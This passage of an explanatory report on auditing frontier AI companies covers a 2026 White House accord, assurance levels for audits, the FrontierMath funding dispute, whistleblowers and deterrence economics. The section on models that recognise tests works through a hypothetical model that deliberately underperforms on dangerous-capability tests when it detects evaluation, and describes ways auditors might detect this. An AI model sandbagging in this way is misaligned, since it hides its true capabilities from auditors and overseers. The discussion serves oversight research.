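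- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems

The accord is voluntary, though the signatories accept that lawmakers may later make it law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves", which is a fair description of three of the four promises. The outside auditor could add more than self-policing, depending on who does the audit and what they may examine.

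The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have the board committee meet to review its compliance.

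The accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could hire an auditor on 30 December, show it nothing until the summer, and still meet the hiring deadline. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the accord has no clear penalty for missing a date. Oddly, the auditor arrives a month before the standards are due. The company will write those standards itself, so it could set them low enough to pass.

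### Whether the auditors will check public statements

Under the accord, auditors assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The White House's December statement describes the job more broadly as monitoring "model safety" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Neither description mentions advertisements, benchmark scores or system cards.

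Mark Zuckerberg said the aim was to give people confidence that the technology "works in the way that we intend", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). But a product can work as its maker intends and still do less than the company advertises. For example, Tesla designed "Full Self-Driving" to require a supervising driver.

The auditors could still find evidence about some public claims. California alleges that OpenAI falsely promised constant oversight of its experimental tests, and an auditor who examined that oversight would know whether the promise was true. But an auditor with the same instructions would have had no reason to look at Llama 4's leaderboard score.

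The public may not see the auditors' findings. The accord says the four layers will give customers and the public confidence, but the reports go to the board, and the company doesn't have to publish them. A company could then announce that independent auditors had found its safeguards sound, when the auditors had examined only a small part of them. The FTC could challenge that announcement as deceptive.

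Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She describes a firm that helps a developer design its controls, agrees to a narrow scope and then issues a favourable report on them. The accord does leave these questions open, though Desai's company sells AI assessments and would gain from rules that kept out less qualified competitors.

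Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the same industry, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. This undercutting is a worse form of Akerlof's problem, because companies buying audits, unlike people buying used cars, may prefer low quality.

### From verifiable claims to four levels of assurance

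The idea behind these audits is older than the accord. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), whose lead author was the policy researcher Miles Brundage, examines how far AI developers can make claims that others can check. It defines a trustworthy developer as one that routinely provides enough evidence for its claims. By this definition, a developer that keeps its evidence to itself isn't trustworthy, even if it has good intentions and its claims are right.

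Six years later, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposed a full system of private auditors under public supervision. The auditors would use non-public information to verify a company's safety and security claims, and would judge the company as a whole rather than one model. Several of its authors work for organisations that test models or insure AI risks, so they too have an interest in more auditing.

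The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Time | Main access | What the auditor can hope to catch | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Some mistakes about one system | Now |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of training and testing logs; interviews across the company | More mistakes, including in how the company makes decisions | During 2026, with investment |
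| 3, high | Several years | Full access to every model; authority to examine any area of concern | Subtle errors and some deception | Not yet |
| 4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and management | Active attempts to deceive | Not yet |

The accord doesn't specify a level, but Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and, as a near-term goal, level 2 for the leading developers. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. Audits at both levels are better at finding honest errors than fraud, so a company that lied carefully could probably pass any audit available today.

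Their scope is also narrower than capability honesty. It covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. When they compared this list with 300 recent AI incidents, they excluded those that did little harm, such as a machine-learning book with invented citations. Workado's 98% accuracy figure would probably fall outside the scope for the same reason, and checking it would remain the FTC's job.

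### What each kind of access can confirm

Most outside testers today have only the public interface, the same access as any customer. This is enough to check what a product does now, as with Air AI's telephone agent. But it doesn't let them tell whether a model fails because it lacks an ability or because a filter blocks the answer, and the company can change the model the next day.

With access to unreleased versions and the filters off, an auditor can measure the model's abilities separately from its safeguards. The auditor can also rerun some of the developer's own tests, which might have explained why Anthropic's score for Claude Sonnet 3.6 was so far below METR's. At level 2 the auditor also compares statistical patterns in the models' behaviour to confirm that the model under audit is the one customers get. This would expose a substitution like Meta's even for a closed model.

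Training records can settle questions that testing cannot, such as how much computing power a company used or whether test questions leaked into the training data. Suppose 60 benchmark questions appear once each in the training data, and an auditor searches a random 1% of it. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. Searching a random 5% raises the chance to about 95%. The auditor must choose the sample, because a company trying to hide the leak would hand over data that didn't contain the questions.

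Interviews show how staff actually made decisions. A testing log may record a low biology score, but an engineer can explain that the team had only two days for testing and never tried the better prompts. Staff can also say how many variants of a model the company tested before publishing one score, or who was watching an experiment on a given night.

An auditor with excellent access to one system can still miss the danger in another. Brundage and colleagues call one version of this mistake "portfolio blindness", in which the auditor examines a company's best-known product and overlooks a riskier one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on experimental models, so even a perfect audit of ChatGPT would not have covered those models.

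### FrontierMath and the hidden sponsor

An auditor with good access also has to be independent, and the history of FrontierMath shows how easily doubts about independence arise. FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research group that later compared Mythos Preview with its rivals, introduced it in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote the problems for the benchmark and kept them unpublished so that they would not leak into training data.

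On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25% on Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, when no other model had passed 2%. Epoch AI first acknowledged OpenAI's support around that time, in a note in its paper. After complaints in January 2025, it explained that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI's contract had stopped it from disclosing this earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and solutions.

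When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI ran its own test and got about 10%, 15 points below OpenAI's figure. OpenAI had used 180 problems and Epoch AI 290. If the two sets were equally hard, the gap is about four times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

The gap between the scores has several innocent explanations, however. OpenAI had said in December that the 25% came from settings that used a lot of computing power, and its chart also showed a lower score close to Epoch AI's. The two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty. Customers also received a different version of o3, which OpenAI had tuned for speed and everyday use. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems.

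The 25% was therefore probably an accurate score for a system that customers couldn't buy, much like Llama 4's second place. But because OpenAI had seen most of the answers, outsiders had to wonder whether the model had too, and their only reassurance was a verbal agreement. That suspicion would hardly have arisen if OpenAI had paid for the test without seeing the problems.

Epoch AI planned to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI as a check, because a model that had memorised the other answers should do worse on those 50. This is a good idea, but 50 problems is a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 25% would typically score anywhere from 13% to 37% on them, so only a large leak would stand out.

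Epoch AI deserves credit for publishing a result that embarrassed its sponsor. The test was honest despite the sponsor's money, though the secrecy made it harder to believe.

### Employees who report false claims

Employees often know that a claim is false long before an auditor arrives. According to the SEC, an employee at Nate told the founder that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Yann LeCun described Meta's choice of Llama 4 models only when he was leaving the company.

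Until May 2024, OpenAI used exit agreements under which departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists reported them.

California's SB 53 now protects only those whistleblowers at frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a serious danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the authorities or to a manager with power to act. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel. A marketing employee who knows that a benchmark score is false would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

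The SEC also pays informants who report misleading claims to investors between 10% and 30% of what it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. An informant who helped it collect $40 million would receive between $4 million and $12 million, which might make up for a lost career. Nobody offers a comparable reward for reporting that a model is more dangerous than its system card suggests.

Whistleblowers and auditors also help each other. An auditor can't search everything, so a tip from an engineer helps the auditor decide where to look. The engineer's word alone may prove little, but the auditor can check it against the logs.

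### Models that recognise a test

A model may also mislead the auditor without anyone at the company intending it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models whether a conversation came from a test or from real use. Given one conversation of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people.

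A model's ability to recognise tests distorts the results only if it behaves differently when tested. Suppose a model can complete 70% of a set of dangerous tasks but deliberately completes only 20% when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. The auditor will measure 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 70, or 30%. The company could publish that figure in good faith and understate the model's dangerous capabilities by more than half.

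To detect whether a model deliberately underperforms in tests, auditors can make the tests more realistic or compare the model's behaviour in them with logs of real use. Brundage and colleagues include a search for deliberate underperformance at level 2, where the auditor can examine some of the model's internal workings as well as its answers. Someone testing through a public interface has little chance of detecting such underperformance, which is one of the better arguments for giving auditors deeper access.

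### When a false claim stops paying

Whether audits make companies more honest depends partly on what happens after an auditor finds something. The economist Gary Becker set out the basic reasoning about crime in 1968. A company that cares only about money will avoid a false claim if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that the authorities catch and penalise it, *F* is the penalty, and *G* is the gain from the claim.

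The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose an inflated safety score would earn a company $30 million in extra contracts.

| Chance of a penalty | Penalty needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|
| 5% | $600 million |
| 10% | $300 million |
| 20% | $150 million |
| 50% | $60 million |
| 100% | $30 million |

Doubling the chance of a penalty halves the fine required, so audits and fines can substitute for each other. Suppose outsiders have a 5% chance of noticing the false score without an audit. An auditor then reruns 20 of the company's 100 published tests, chosen at random, giving a 20% chance of picking the false one. The combined chance of detection is 1 − 0.95 × 0.8, or 24%, and the necessary fine falls from $600 million to $125 million. If the authorities win only half their cases, the chance of a penalty drops to 12% and the fine has to double to $250 million.

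Neither can fully replace the other. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is so far below this gain that even certain detection wouldn't deter the company. The EU's maximum fine, €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, would be enough once the chance of a penalty passed about 5%, ignoring the exchange rate. The White House accord carries no fine, so even a perfect audit would by itself only embarrass the company, and perhaps not much if the report stays with the board.

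Large fines can discourage honest companies from publishing figures, a problem that audits mostly avoid. Suppose an honest company faces a 2% risk that a court will wrongly penalise it for a figure it publishes. With a $600 million fine, that risk costs $12 million on average, and the company may prefer to publish nothing. With a $125 million fine, it costs $2.5 million. Fines also can't deter a company that has no money left to pay them, as Air AI showed. For both reasons, more auditing with moderate fines seems better than rare enforcement with enormous ones.

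### Objections to auditing

The most familiar danger is capture, in which auditors come to serve the companies that pay them. Enron, an American energy company, and Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed after auditors approved false accounts. Brundage and colleagues trace such failures to auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. With only six companies in the accord, AI auditors could easily end up in the same position, since an auditor with three clients that pay equally would lose a third of its income by offending one.

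Proposals for outside audits include disclosing financial ties, stopping companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and creating a body to supervise the auditors. Good experimental evidence shows that such changes can work. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo and colleagues studied factories in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment made these changes together, so it can't show which mattered most, but the six AI companies could easily pay into a similar fund.

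Cost is a weaker objection for those six companies than for their smaller competitors. Ten specialists working for six months at $300,000 a year each would cost $1.5 million, which OpenAI could easily afford but which might put a start-up out of business. Desai wants requirements to match the risk so that smaller developers can take part.

For the large companies, time may be the bigger problem. A level 2 audit takes months, and Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1 in about half a year. By the time an auditor finishes a report, few people could still be using the model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want findings to expire when the facts behind them change, with automatic monitoring between the longer reviews.

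Companies also have legitimate secrets. Every auditor with access to a model's weights is another person a spy could bribe or hack. An audit team can reduce this risk by letting only a few members see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises. The public will still get a summary at best, and readers may assume it guarantees more than it does. People often make the same mistake about financial audits, which don't guarantee that a company is free of fraud.

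Finally, audits could make companies less open. A company that expects someone to check its claims may make fewer of them, or vaguer ones. Employees may also stop writing down doubts like "essentially zero" if they know an auditor will read their messages. Regulators could limit the first problem by requiring every developer to report certain test results. The second is harder to prevent, though an auditor who can rerun the tests depends less on what employees wrote about them.
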